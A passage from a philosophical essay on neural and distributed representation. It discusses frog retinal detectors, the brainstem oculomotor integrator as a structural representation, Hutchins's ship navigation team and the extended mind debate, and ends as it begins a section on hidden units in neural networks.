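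Some bacteria release a signalling molecule when their neighbours become numerous enough, and others respond by joining them in a film that sticks to a surface. This may keep them all close to a supply of nutrients. So a bacterium, being an organism, may count as a receiver of meaningful signals, while a neuron does not.

Cao concluded that signals between single neurons are at best weakly meaningful, and that representing the outside world requires the whole animal as receiver. The frog meets her requirements for a receiver because it gets food by using what its eyes provide and can respond in different ways. But a single neuron usually contributes only a little to what an animal does. In toads, at least seven types of tectal cell send signals to the centres that control movement. The burst from a T5.2 cell before a turn shows that one cell's activity can predict behaviour, but not that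 the cell produces the behaviour on its own.

Rathkopf grants that neurons transmit information in the mathematical sense introduced by Claude Shannon. For two variables X and Y, the amount is

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is our uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If an insect is present half the time, our uncertainty about its presence is one bit. If a cell fires exactly when the insect is there, knowing whether the cell is firing removes all the uncertainty, and the cell carries one bit about the insect. But the insect's presence carries one bit about the cell as well, and a firing pin may carry just as much about a trigger. Information of this kind needs no receiver, so it can't by itself distinguish representations from relays.

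Rathkopf nevertheless thinks that neuroscientists' measurements of information involve more than correlation. He cites an estimate that a neuron in the frog's hearing system transmits 133 bits per second, at 90 per cent efficiency. Such figures describe how well a neuron performs with stimuli it is suited to, so the experimenter has to choose natural ones. Lettvin and colleagues had made the same choice when they used flies and grass instead of spots of light. They compared the eye to a man who watches the clouds and reports to a weather station in a code that nobody could learn by flashing lights at him.

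The comparison includes a weather station, and what corresponds to it in the frog depends on the choice of receiver. If the receiver is the next neuron, the system consists of two cells, and the signal between them is interior to that system. On Cao's view, the signal then has little or no content about the world outside the frog. If the receiver is the animal, the signal is interior to the animal and may help to represent an insect. But the vehicle is then likely to be a pattern of activity across many cells rather than the firing of one. Moving the boundary outwards can therefore change which physical state is the representation, as well as where it lies.

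The animal is also an odd receiver, because the eye sending the signals is part of the animal. We might instead treat the rest of the frog as the receiver, including the tectum, the muscles and the stomach that benefits from the catch. Cao's requirements would still apply, but only to something large enough to act and be fed.

Lettvin and colleagues temporarily disconnected the cells from this receiver. They cut one optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months, until the fibres had grown back to the right places and layers in the tectum. Until then, nothing in the brain could use signals from that eye. If a fly passed and a convexity detector fired, Neander and Millikan could still say what the firing was about, because cutting the nerve did not change the history that gave the cells and their consumers their functions. But the signal could not help the frog catch the fly. It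 may have kept its content, but it had no representational role until the nerve grew back.

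## The brain circuit that holds the eyes in position

The frog's cells fire while an insect passes and stop once it has gone. Some circuits keep firing after their input stops. One of the best studied is the *oculomotor integrator*, a brainstem network in fish, monkeys and people that turns a brief signal for eye velocity into a lasting signal for eye position. The circuit may also be a small internal model of the eye. If it is, there is a stronger case for calling its states representations than there is for the frog's cells.

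### From velocity to position

Looking to the side requires two commands to the eye muscles. A strong, brief burst turns the eyes, and a weaker, steady command holds them there against the elastic tissue that pulls them back towards the centre. Shadmehr (2017), in *Distinct neural circuits for control of movement vs. holding still*, attributes the commands to different circuits. One produces the burst, and the other, the integrator, turns the burst into the steady command.

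To integrate, in the mathematical sense, is to add up a changing quantity over time. If v is the eye's velocity and p its position, then

p(t) = p(0) + ∫₀ᵗ v(u) du.

An eye that starts at the centre and turns at 100 degrees a second for 0.1 second ends at 10 degrees. If it then turns back at 50 degrees a second for 0.1 second, it ends at 5 degrees.

David Robinson inferred the integrator from a model before anyone had recorded from it. He had found cells that fire only in bursts, while the neurons that drive the eye muscles fire in a burst followed by a steady rate, so something had to supply the steady part. The reflex that keeps the view still when the head turns also needs an integrator, because the inner ear signals how fast the head is turning, but the eyes have to stay turned after the head has stopped.

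No biological integrator is perfect. If its signal leaks away, the eye drifts back towards the centre according to

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−t/τ),

where E₀ is the starting angle and the time constant τ measures how slowly the signal fades. With a τ of 20 seconds, which is typical of a healthy integrator, an eye at 10 degrees is still at about 9 degrees after two seconds. With a τ of 1 second it is at 1.4 degrees, and with a τ of 0.1 second it is back at the centre for all practical purposes. People who have lost the integrator can hold their eyes still in only one position. Whenever they look elsewhere, their eyes slide back.

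### How the circuit keeps its level

The effect of an input on a single neuron usually fades within a tenth of a second or so. A network can hold a signal for longer if its neurons excite one another. Let r be the network's activity, τ₀ the time constant it would have without feedback, and w the fraction of its activity that it feeds back to itself. When there is no input,

τ₀ · dr/dt = −r + wr,

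so the activity fades with the time constant τ = τ₀/(1 − w).

If τ₀ is 0.1 second, the network needs a w of 0.995 to reach 20 seconds. Losing one per cent of the feedback would cut the 20 seconds to less than 7. If w rose above 1, the activity would grow by itself and the eyes would drift outwards.

In 1996 Sebastian Seung described such a network as a *line attractor*. Its stable states form a line, with one state for each eye position. A burst of input moves the network along the line to a new state, where it stays.

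Recordings from fish broadly fit this description. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* explains that the integrator receives a copy of the velocity signal, and that its neurons fire at rates that are linearly related to eye position and remain stable without visual feedback. When researchers used light to briefly silence the integrator on one side of a zebrafish's brain, the eye on that side shifted towards the centre and stayed there. This experiment is the same kind of test as raising the total in the multiplier's register.

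In *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior* (2024), Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues looked for the feedback in the wiring. They photographed thin slices of a six-day-old zebrafish's brainstem with an electron microscope and traced 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses, the contacts between neurons. Among the cells that control the eyes, they found two loops, each made of three groups of neurons that excite one another in a circle. One loop mainly serves the eye on its own side of the head, and the other mainly serves the opposite eye.

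They then built a model directly from the wiring. The strength of the connection to neuron i from neuron j was

W_ij = ±β · N_ij / Σ_k N_ik,

where N_ij is the number of synapses that i receives from j, the sum counts all the synapses that i receives, and β is one scaling factor for the whole network. After a simulated burst, the model predicted how strongly the firing of different populations of cells should depend on eye position. The predictions matched recordings from other fish quite well. They did not match when the researchers counted every place where two neurons merely came close to each other as a synapse.

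The researchers compared populations of cells because they couldn't match individual cells between fish. They also chose β so that the model's activity would persist, so the wiring explains how the work of holding the eyes in position is spread over the cells, but not how the brain gets the total feedback so close to the right value. The best fit used a τ₀ of about 1 second, the same figure found in earlier experiments that inactivated part of the circuit. With that τ₀, a w of 0.95 gives a time constant of 20 seconds, and losing 1% of the feedback reduces it to about 17 seconds.

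### An inner model of the eye

An S-representation belongs to an inner model and represents by its place in that model, as a dot on a map represents a town by its place among the other dots. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2024) identifies the map analogy as a key motive for the idea. A traveller finds her way by exploiting a match between the layout of the map and the layout of the land. If a brain succeeds by exploiting a similar match, it seems to have representations for the same reason a traveller does. Ramsey accepts this reasoning, but he thinks that only classical theories posit inner models, while newer theories of neural networks mostly posit receptors like the frog's cells.

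Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, argues that the newer theories also posit inner models, citing computational work on the control of eye movements. The eye's position is the integral of its velocity, and the integrator's activity is the integral of its input, so the circuit's states are related to each other in the same way as the eye's velocity and position. Suppose that each degree adds 4 spikes a second to an integrator cell's firing rate. A burst that turns the eye by 10 degrees then adds 40 spikes a second, and a burst that turns it back by 5 degrees removes 20. Shagrir (2010), in *Brains as analog-model computers*, had already proposed the term "analog-model" for this kind of computing, though by "analog" he did not mean that the quantities vary continuously.

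In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015), Gładziejewski takes a general definition of such a match from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Let V be a set of inner items with relations R_V, and O a set of outer items with relations R_O. The two systems resemble each other if we can pair at least some items in V with items in O, and at least some relations in R_V with relations in R_O, so that whenever a relation holds among the inner items, its partner holds among the corresponding outer ones. For the integrator, V contains levels of activity and O contains eye positions. The relation "fires faster than" in R_V corresponds to "is further to the right than" in R_O.

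Because of this match, the circuit's status as a representation at first seems not to depend on which system is being explained. The circuit's activity is a running total of its input, and the eye's position is a running total of its movements, whether a physiologist is studying one brainstem cell or the whole fish.

Matches like this are too common to establish representation on their own. A tap that runs at 100 millilitres a second for 0.1 second adds 10 millilitres to a bath, so the bath matches the eye number for number, and the integrator matches the bath. If we may choose any relation, almost anything will match. We can pair the states for 5, 10 and 15 degrees with a spoon, a hat and a bell, and define a relation that holds from the spoon to the hat and from the hat to the bell. Matching is also symmetric, so if it were enough for representation, the eye would represent the circuit.

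Gładziejewski answers that although similarities may be easy to find, exploitable ones are not. A similarity is exploitable if a part needs it to do its job. Emptying the bath would not make the fish's gaze drift, but a mismatch between the integrator and the eye would leave the fish looking in the wrong direction. This answer seems right, but it again makes representation relative to a system, because a match can only be exploitable for some system.

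### What it takes to exploit a match

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with what a system is for. A system has a *task function* if it produces some outcome robustly, from a range of inputs and in varied conditions, and if something has stabilised its tendency to do so. The stabilising process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival. Keeping the gaze steady fits this description, because a fish does it from many starting angles and in the dark, and a fish with blurred vision will struggle to feed.

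On Shea's account, a structural match gives inner states their content only if it helps explain how the system performs its task functions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the inner states, and the matching relation in the world must be relevant to the task. His main example is the rat's hippocampus, where certain cells fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. If the rat compares routes by running through chains of these cells, it exploits the match between the cells' links and distances on the ground. If nothing in its brain used the links, the match would still exist, but it would not make the cells a map for the rat.

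Gładziejewski lists four conditions and thinks that any part of a system that meets all four works enough like a map to be called a representation. He does not present the conditions as a definition.

1. **Structural resemblance.** The part resembles what it represents in structure, and its success depends on the resemblance.
2. **Action guidance.** Another part, the consumer, relies on it to act in a way that suits conditions outside.
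3. **Decouplability.** It can guide action without being in causal contact with what it represents.
4. **Error detection.** The mechanism can detect when the representation has led it astray.

He illustrates them with a driverless car, an example that Ramsey took from Cummins. The car has to get through an S-shaped track without hitting the walls. It contains an S-shaped groove, and a rudder that slides along the groove turns the steering wheel. The groove represents the track, and the steering wheel is the consumer. The car succeeds only if the groove's shape matches the track's.

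A key meets the first two conditions, since it opens a lock only if their shapes match, but it does not represent the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds the third condition, which has a weak and a strong form. The groove is *weakly* decouplable because neither it nor the steering wheel touches the track, although the car as a whole does. It would be *strongly* decouplable if the car could use a miniature of itself to try out different grooves before reaching the track. The car could meet the fourth condition if it had sensors that registered bumps against the walls and made it choose another groove.

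The integrator meets the first two conditions, with the neurons that drive the muscles as its consumer. It also seems to meet the fourth. If the eye drifts when it should be still, the image slides across the retina, and the brain can use this slip to adjust the feedback. Researchers simulated such drift in goldfish by moving the surroundings at a speed that depended on where the fish was looking. After about a day, the fish's eyes drifted in the dark, inwards or outwards depending on the training, because the circuit had adjusted to compensate for the simulated drift.

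The third condition is harder to meet. The groove never touches the track, but the integrator drives the eye whose position it is supposed to represent. It can do so in the dark, without any signal from the retina, but it is still causally connected to the eye. Holding the eyes still is also not the same as trying out a glance in advance. One of Gładziejewski's own, more ambitious examples of a representational mechanism comes from Rick Grush's theory that the brain contains emulators, which imitate the body's behaviour and can run offline in planning and imagery.

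In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin doubts that neuroscientists have observed any structural representations in the brain. The fish studies leave room for this doubt because they show only that the activity persists and varies with eye position. Whether it is also a structural representation depends on how the rest of the brain uses it.

### Are these just receptors?

Morgan thinks that Ramsey was wrong to accept S-representations while rejecting receptors, because once we spell out both notions, everything that satisfies one satisfies the other. For example, a thermometer is a receptor because its column responds to the temperature. But it is also an S-representation, because the order of its column heights matches the order of the temperatures, and people exploit that match when they read it. Conversely, the car's rudder also behaves like a receptor, because its place in the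 groove varies reliably with the car's place on the track.

Morgan adds that plants contain structural representations too. A plant's daily clock has a cycle of inner states that matches the cycle of day and night, and it keeps running for a while in constant darkness. He allows that such states may be genuine representations, but he denies that they are distinctively mental. He thinks structural representations seem special to us because we confuse them with the mental models people use when they remember or imagine things.

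Shea rejects the merger and argues that exploiting a structural match is not just a way of exploiting a correlation. The integrator helps to show why. Suppose it had 41 states, one for each whole degree from 20 left to 20 right. The circuit could follow a single rule from any starting state, moving one step along the line for each degree of movement. If we shuffled the states so that the one for 10 degrees sat next to the one for 3, the rule would send the eye to the wrong place, and the circuit would need separate instructions for every starting state. By contrast, a receptor that triggers a separate response in each of its states can still work after shuffling if we reconnect each state to its old response.

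But this test doesn't clearly separate the integrator from ordinary receptors. A heater that works harder the further the temperature falls also relies on the order of its sensor's states, and its sensor is an ordinary receptor. Morgan seems to be right that many receptors have some structure that a system uses. Shea can still say that the integrator depends on more structure, because it uses relations among its own states to get from one to the next.

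A hydraulic jack presents a further problem. Each stroke of the pump adds fluid to the cylinder, and the car rises in proportion. The volume of fluid is a running total of the strokes, just as the car's height is a running total of its movements, and the jack works only because the two match. Nobody would say that the fluid represents the car's height. If the jack leaks, the fluid and the car go down together, so the volume never gives the wrong height.

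An integrator that did nothing but drive the eye muscles would be uncomfortably like a jack. When it leaks, the eye drifts along with it. Whether its state can be wrong depends on whether we treat it as a report or an order, a distinction that Shea develops under the names of descriptive and directive representation:

| What happens | As a report of where the eye is | As an order for where it should be |
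|---|---|---|
| A weak muscle leaves the eye at 7 degrees while the circuit holds 10 | Mistaken | Right, but not carried out |
| The circuit leaks from 10 degrees to 9, and the eye follows | Correct | Wrong, but carried out |

Physiologists have had a related disagreement about what some of these neurons contribute. In *A Reevaluation of the Inverse Dynamic Model for Eye Movements*, Green, Meng and Angelaki (2007) re-examined the traditional view that these neurons supply the "eye position" part of the command to the muscles. A firing rate that varies with eye position could be part of a command, a copy of a command or an estimate of where the eye is, so plotting one against the other cannot show which it is.

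### From the circuit to the whole animal

If we draw the boundary around the integrator alone, the velocity signal is its input and the position signal is its output, so both are exterior. If we move the boundary outwards to include the eye and its muscles, the position signal becomes interior. It then qualifies as an IO-representation if adding up velocities is a sub-task of looking at something, just as adding is a sub-task of multiplying. Moving the boundary doesn't change the wiring, the time constant or the match with the eye.

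If we move the boundary inwards instead, we may lose the match. One group of neurons in the zebrafish sends hardly anything to the motor neurons and mostly exchanges signals with the other loop. A single neuron without input from the rest of the network would not hold a position for long. So the match doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it is a property of the network that not every part of it shares.

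Enlarging the system to the whole animal also adds other possible users of the signal, which is more important. To reach for a cup, a monkey has to combine the position of the cup's image on its retina with the direction of its gaze. Suppose that the part of its brain that controls the arm uses a copy of the integrator's signal. If a weak muscle leaves the eye at 7 degrees while the signal indicates 10, and the cup's image falls in the middle of the retina, the arm will reach 3 degrees too far. The signal has then misled the part of the brain that controls the arm, which is something the fluid in a jack could never do. Doctors see a similar error, called past-pointing, in patients with a newly weakened eye muscle, though it need not come from this circuit.

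The arm's control system makes this error possible whether or not a scientist includes the arm in her study. If she studies only the eye, she leaves out the evidence that the signal works as a report, but it still works as one. The same is true of error detection. The retina and the pathways that adjust the feedback lie outside the integrator, so a study of the integrator alone would miss them, but they would still correct the circuit.

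Shea and Gładziejewski disagree about where the circuit's function comes from. Gładziejewski uses the causal-role notion of function, which lets the explainer's interests select the phenomenon to be explained, though he insists that an explanation is accurate only if the mechanism exists. Shea's task functions give the explainer less choice, because selection, learning or survival has already determined which outcomes count. The two accounts have different implications for an exact copy of the circuit newly assembled inside a living fish. Gładziejewski could say that the copy represented the eye's position from the start, while on Shea's account it would first need a short history of helping the fish.

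Now suppose that a laboratory removed the circuit, kept it alive in a dish and connected it to a motor that turned a camera. Its activity would still match the movements of the fish's eye, but nothing would depend on that match any more. The camera would point in the right direction only if the circuit's activity matched the camera's angle. If another device used the signal to work out what the camera was pointed at, the circuit would have the same kind of role as before, but in a different system, and its signal would be about the camera's angle rather than the eye's position.

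## A navigation team on a ship's bridge

In *Cognition in the Wild*, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) treated a team of US Navy navigators as a single computing system. On his account, the system's inner representations include spoken numbers and pencil lines. An investigator on the ship's bridge can therefore hear some of the system's inner states, whereas she would have to open up an adding machine or a fish to find its inner states.

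### Taking a fix

Hutchins recorded the team at work on a helicopter transport ship in San Diego harbour. Keller and Bazerman (1996) describe the routine in *Review Symposium*. Up to ten people work out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. A sailor on each side of the ship sights landmarks through an *alidade*, a viewing device with a compass scale. The sailor reads each landmark's *bearing* (its direction from the ship in degrees clockwise from north) and reports it over an intercom. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearing in a log and repeats it aloud. A plotter sets the angle on a *hoey*, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line on the chart. The team uses three landmarks each time they work out the position, while another sailor measures the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervise the work and give orders to the helmsman.

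The ship's position is the point where the lines cross. For example, on a chart marked in nautical miles, with x pointing east and y pointing north, landmark A is at (0, 0) and landmark B is at (4, 0). From the ship, A bears 315°, or north-west, so the ship lies south-east of A, on the line y = −x. B bears 045°, or north-east, so the ship lies south-west of B, on the line y = x − 4. The lines cross where −x = x − 4, which puts the ship at (2, −2).

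Two such lines cross somewhere even if one of the bearings is wrong. Suppose the recorder mishears B's bearing as 050°. The lines now cross at about (1.83, −1.83), a quarter of a mile from the ship, and nothing on the chart looks wrong. A third bearing can reveal the mistake. If landmark C, at (2, 3), bears 000°, or due north, the ship lies on the line x = 2. All three lines would meet at (2, −2) if the bearings were correct, but with the misheard one they form a triangle with corners near (2, −2), (1.83, −1.83) and (2, −1.68).

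Bearings are never perfect, so the lines usually form a small triangle, and the team assumes the ship is inside it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *There is no new thing under the sun* says that navigators soon learn to judge the compass error from the triangle's size.

### Outside each sailor, inside the team

A bearing changes its vehicle several times on its way to the chart:

| Vehicle | Output of | Input to |
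|---|---|---|
| Reading of 045° on the scale | Alidade | Bearing taker |
| The spoken words "zero four five" | Bearing taker | Recorder |
| Entry in the log, repeated aloud | Recorder | Plotter |
| Line on the chart | Plotter | Navigator |

The bearing's content stays the same throughout: B lies north-east of the ship. The team gets something new, the ship's position, only when the plotter looks for where the lines cross.

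The words "zero four five" are the bearing taker's output and the recorder's input, so they are exterior to both. They are interior to the team, because they help explain how it fixes the ship's position. The line on the chart is likewise exterior to the plotter and interior to the team. If we then ask how the crew steers through the harbour, the fix becomes interior too, because the navigator uses it to give orders.

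The standard of correctness depends on which system is being explained, as in the multiplier. A plotter who hears 050° and draws the line for 050° has made no mistake, but if that bearing is wrong, the team has the wrong position.

Hutchins applied Marr's three levels to this work. He argued that a single description at the computational level covers the constraints on every known technical form of human navigation. Micronesian navigators, who traditionally find their way without charts by watching islands move against the rising and setting points of stars, differ from Navy navigators at the two lower levels. He defined computation broadly, as the propagation of representational states across media, so that one vocabulary could describe what happens inside people's heads and between people.

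Hutchins claims, in the section of his book titled "Stepping Inside the Cognitive System", that we can describe the basic computations of navigation at all three levels entirely in terms of representations anybody can observe. This case has an advantage over the others because he could record the intermediate results on tape.

But he directly observed only vehicles and what people did with them. He accepts that processes inside the sailors' heads, such as how the bearing taker recognises the right tower, remain obscure. Hearing a number also doesn't prove that anybody used it. A plotter who could see the coast might draw the line by eye, so a researcher would have to supply a wrong bearing to find out whether the plotter used the number.

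Hutchins also thinks cognitive science made a category error when it mistook the abilities of a person working with tools and other people for properties of what is inside the person. One of his examples is what he calls the three-minute rule. A nautical mile is very nearly 2,000 yards, and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship that covers 1,000 yards in three minutes is making ten knots. The navigator seems to calculate a speed, but only has to drop two zeros from the distance in yards. Hutchins has since admitted that the book's account of how such abilities arise was "profoundly incomplete".

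### Borrowed content

Hutchins's claim is related to the *extended mind* hypothesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, but it concerns a larger system. *In Search of Clarity about Parity* (Wheeler, 2011) describes the hypothesis as the view that the physical mechanisms of mind sometimes extend beyond their traditional boundaries. Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with a memory disorder who writes down what he needs to remember. They argue that his notebook does for him what memory does for other people, and should count as part of his mind.

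Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa disagree. They hold that cognitive processes involve *original* content, which does not depend on anybody's conventions, and that the content of a chart or a notebook is *borrowed*. The numeral "045" stands for north-east only because people have agreed to use numerals and degrees in that way.

This objection is about what makes a process cognitive, so it doesn't count against the team's interior representations. An entry in the log can be wrong about where B lies, whatever the source of its content. Ryder takes it as known that words, maps and pictures are representations, and asks whether there are psychological ones too. By that standard, the bearings on the bridge have a better claim to be representations than any state inside a frog.

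Somebody might object that the bearings have a function only because people read them. This doesn't lead to a regress, because reading a scale is easier than fixing a position. But Hutchins's explanation doesn't cover what happens inside each sailor, so psychology has to explain that.

We can test whether the bearings need people to read them by replacing the sailors with cameras and a computer that plots the lines. The signal for B's bearing would still have to be accurate about B for the fix to be correct. Some of the signal's content would still come from people, because engineers would have chosen the code, but the signal would play the same role in fixing the ship's position without anyone reading it.

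*The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010) includes a chapter by Adams and Aizawa and Clark's reply to it. Adams and Aizawa joke that a pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark answers that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, although it is part of a system that does. Elsewhere he points out that a person may reason by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets, and that these circles get their meaning from a convention even though they are in the head.

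Adams and Aizawa can reply that the mental picture also has original content, because it is a picture of circles. But if only some parts of a process need original content, the navigation team meets that condition too, because the sailors' perceptions have it. Adams and Aizawa would then need another reason to draw the mind's boundary at the sailor's skin. Clark (2011) thinks there is no good reason to carve up the mind at "merely metabolic joints".

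### Is the team a single cognitive system?

Robert Rupert objects in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2010) that Clark and Chalmers's appeal to parity between inner and outer processes does not determine which processes are cognitive. His own answer starts from what makes a system a unit and does not depend on whether a process lies inside the skin.

The argument has two steps, which Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, calls "at least one" and "at most one". Psychologists have found stable patterns in how individuals behave across many tasks and materials. The best explanation is that each person contains at least one integrated cognitive system. We can then explain what a person does with a notebook or a chart by describing how that system uses it. Saying that the person and the chart together form a second cognitive system adds an entity without explaining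 anything more.

The second step assumes that the larger system would hold together differently from the inner one. Rupert therefore needs a general account of what holds a cognitive system together, which he bases on which mechanisms work together across many kinds of intelligent behaviour. For each kind, we take every group of mechanisms that has contributed to it and ask how likely some members are to contribute, given that the rest do. We rank these probabilities, keep those above a natural gap, and count how often each mechanism appears among them. The mechanisms that appear much more often than the others make up the system.

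When a system avoids obstacles, for example, the mechanism that detects edges almost always contributes when the mechanism that works out shape from shading contributes. Even four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour yield fifty probabilities, so this defines integration but is hardly a practical procedure.

By this test, the hoey falls outside the plotter's cognitive system. When the plotter is working on a fix, the hoey contributes nearly every time the brain's edge detectors do. But the plotter also plays cards, writes letters and finds the way to the mess, and all of these activities use the edge detectors without using the hoey.

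The team is harder to judge. Its members and tools work together, but mostly on navigation, and Rupert says that "all bets are off" for a subject without a reasonably wide range of intelligent behaviour. He insists that his test is neutral about where a system's parts are located, so a crew that stayed together for years and worked on many kinds of problem might pass it.

Defenders of group minds want a less demanding standard. Theiner and colleagues (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue that groups have cognitive capacities that depend on how they are organised and are more than the sum of their members' abilities. Hutchins had reached a related conclusion by simulating communities of small neural networks, in which more communication was not always better. When a major mechanical failure disrupted the team's usual procedure, its members improvised new ones that soon settled into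 a routine. Rupert (2011), in *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds*, discusses an argument based on such effects, which no individual intends.

These findings support treating the team as a system with its own capacities, but a system can have such capacities without having a mind. The till can price apples because of how its parts are connected, and neither the scale nor the multiplying circuit could do it alone. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues similarly that when we say a group solved a problem, we need only mean that several agents brought about the outcome, even if none of them could have done so alone.

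So Rupert may well be right that the team is not a cognitive system. But the till isn't one either, and its weight figure is still interior to it. His argument from simplicity is a reason not to posit an extra mind on the bridge. We can still say that the recorder and the plotter are parts of something that fixes positions, because the simpler account, in which sailors use tools and talk to one another, already includes those parts and what passes between them.

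### Representations that are not mental

Being a representation and being a mental representation therefore seem to come apart. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, develops an account of the second that leaves the first open. He considers states that track something, as the frog's cells track small, dark, moving things, and says that such a state is a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

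1. It belongs to an *architecture*, an organised set of interacting parts that explains intelligent behaviour.
2. It helps to guide that behaviour partly because of what it tracks.
3. It has this role because of distinctively cognitive processing, such as adjusting the connections in a network to reduce its errors.

Suppose a state in a woman's brain varies with the presence of her acquaintance John and helps to produce behaviour such as greeting him and returning his umbrella. If it also leads her to say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom, she has misrepresented Tom. We could avoid calling this a mistake by saying that the state stands for "John or Tom", but Rupert thinks such a theory would fit her past behaviour too closely and predict her future behaviour badly.

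Rupert also uses the conditions to answer Ramsey, who doubts that states like the frog's do more than relay a signal. Rupert replies that an edge detector in the visual cortex helps a person to see a table, and then to put a cup on it or push it against a door. Relays outside cognitive systems contribute to nothing like this. The ingredients can be common and still help to explain cognition, just as electrical forces act everywhere and biologists still appeal to them to explain how cells copy DNA.

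The line on the chart guides the ship past landmark B because it tracks where B is, so it meets the second condition. Whether it meets the other two depends on the team. If the team has no cognitive architecture, the line is not one of the team's mental representations. It is not one of the plotter's either, because it lies outside the plotter's architecture, but it still represents a bearing.

Rupert would not draw this conclusion from his account alone. He takes no stand on whether representations in general form a real kind, and he allows that they might be everywhere or might all be mental. But the example of the chart is enough to establish the conclusion without his theory, unless we are willing to say that charts represent nothing.

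The boundary matters more to whether a representation is mental than to whether it is a representation at all. If the team were integrated in Rupert's sense, and its way of processing information were distinctively cognitive, the words "zero four five" would count as one of its mental representations, even though the sailor's voice and what the words stand for would be the same.

### What limits the choice of boundary

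A critic could object that if a team can count as a system, anything can. The critic could cite Hutchins himself, who says that researchers put up the boundaries he wants to soften primarily for analytic convenience, and that he moves them because he takes a different perspective. This could suggest that the researcher decides where the team ends, and so what is interior to it.

Hutchins does offer a criterion, however. According to Rupert, it places the edge of a cognitive system where there is a steep drop in the density of interaction among media, meaning the exchange and transformation of representations. In a three-minute cycle, several bearings pass from the bearing takers to the recorder and then to the plotter, but none goes to the ship's cook, so the cook is outside the system by this criterion.

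Dense communication is not enough to make people part of the system, though. Two cooks who talk all afternoon may exchange more words than the navigators do, but adding them to the team would explain nothing about the fix. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) give a better guide in *Distributed Cognition*, where they say that the functional relationships among its elements mark the limits of a cognitive process, whether or not the elements are close together. By this standard, the process includes a bearing taker out on the side of the ship but not a visitor leaning on the chart table.

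We can check such relationships by experiment. Changing B's bearing from 045° to 050° moves the fix by a quarter of a mile. But if we group the plotter, the cook's radio and a novel in somebody's bunk, turning a page of the novel doesn't change what the plotter or the radio does. This collection has no task at which it could succeed or fail, so it has no sub-tasks and no interior representations.

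As in the earlier cases, our interests determine which capacity we explain, but not which parts contribute to it. The helmsman is outside the system that fixes the ship's position but inside the one that steers it through the harbour. Bruno Latour, in the same review symposium, thinks Hutchins should have looked beyond the ship. The engineers and cartographers who made the charts also put some of the landmarks in place. For the three-minute fix, a landmark is part of what the team has to represent, but for the longer project of making a coast navigable, it is a piece of equipment, like the chart.

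Clark and Hutchins disagree about what brings the parts together. Clark says people recruit whatever mix of resources will solve a problem with the least effort. The resulting system is centred on the organism and grows or shrinks with the task. In a 2011 symposium on Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Hutchins replied that this overstates the brain's role. He thinks *cultural practices*, the things people do in coordination with one another, organise most of what Clark describes. To see a constellation, for instance, we have to attend to certain stars in a way we learn from other people.

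Hutchins's answer suits the bridge better. Regulations and training determine in advance that the bearing taker uses the alidade and whom the bearing taker reports to, and they keep the team working in the same way when one sailor replaces another. The team's boundary is therefore more than a convenience for an anthropologist, since the sailors would pass bearings to one another every three minutes even if nobody had come aboard to study them.

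After an accident, a court may use the log to establish where the ship was. By then the team no longer uses the entry "045" to fix the ship's position, but the entry still represents the bearing of landmark B, and it can still be wrong.

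## Hidden layers and written reasoning in neural networks

An engineer can read every intermediate result in an artificial neural network exactly, but nobody chose what those results would stand for, unlike the bearings on the ship's bridge, which are in a code that the sailors learned. The network has simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a new number. Training gradually changes the weights until the outputs are mostly right. The units between input and output are *hidden units*, and the list of their values for one input is an *activation vector*.

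### Mines, rocks and family trees

Ramsey gives the example of a small network that learns to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. After training, its hidden units respond differently to mines and rocks. Ramsey regards them as receptors, like the frog's cells, and so as mere relays.

Some of his critics answer by citing a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. Hinton invented an English family and an Italian family whose trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relation, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to name the right relative. Hinton trained it on 100 of the 104 facts and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another. Some hidden units had come to separate the English from the Italians, others the generations, and others the branches of the family, although nothing in the input marked these differences.

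Ramsey accepts that a diagram of names and arrows can serve as an inner model of a family. His critics argue that Hinton's network succeeds for the same reason, because relations among its hidden patterns match those among the relatives. They conclude that if the diagram contains S-representations, the network does too.

Ramsey already considered evidence of this kind. Researchers often sort a network's activation vectors into clusters, and he objects that clusters show only how the units respond. We can read the clusters as representations only if we already assume that the units represent. His critics would accept a match between the hidden patterns and the family as evidence of representation. Ramsey would also want evidence that the network depends on the match, as the driverless car depends on its groove.

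An experiment could satisfy both sides. Suppose we change only the values that mark Colin's generation so that they mark his parents' generation. If the network then answers as though we had asked about one of his parents, it uses those values as a stand-in for a place in the family tree. If its answers become random, the clusters may be a by-product.

The same critics doubt Ramsey's argument for IO-representations. Repeated addition looks like a natural part of multiplication, they say, but nobody can name the natural parts of recognising a face, and the parts may differ between people or even between occasions. This is a good reason not to guess a system's sub-tasks from its task, but the sub-tasks needn't look natural to us as long as experiments can find them.

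### Testing for information, use and error

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers apply the word "representation" to practically any causal step between a network's input and its output. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that they also use "feature" sometimes for something inside the network and sometimes for what that thing responds to, such as a dog's snout, which confuses a representation's vehicle with its content.

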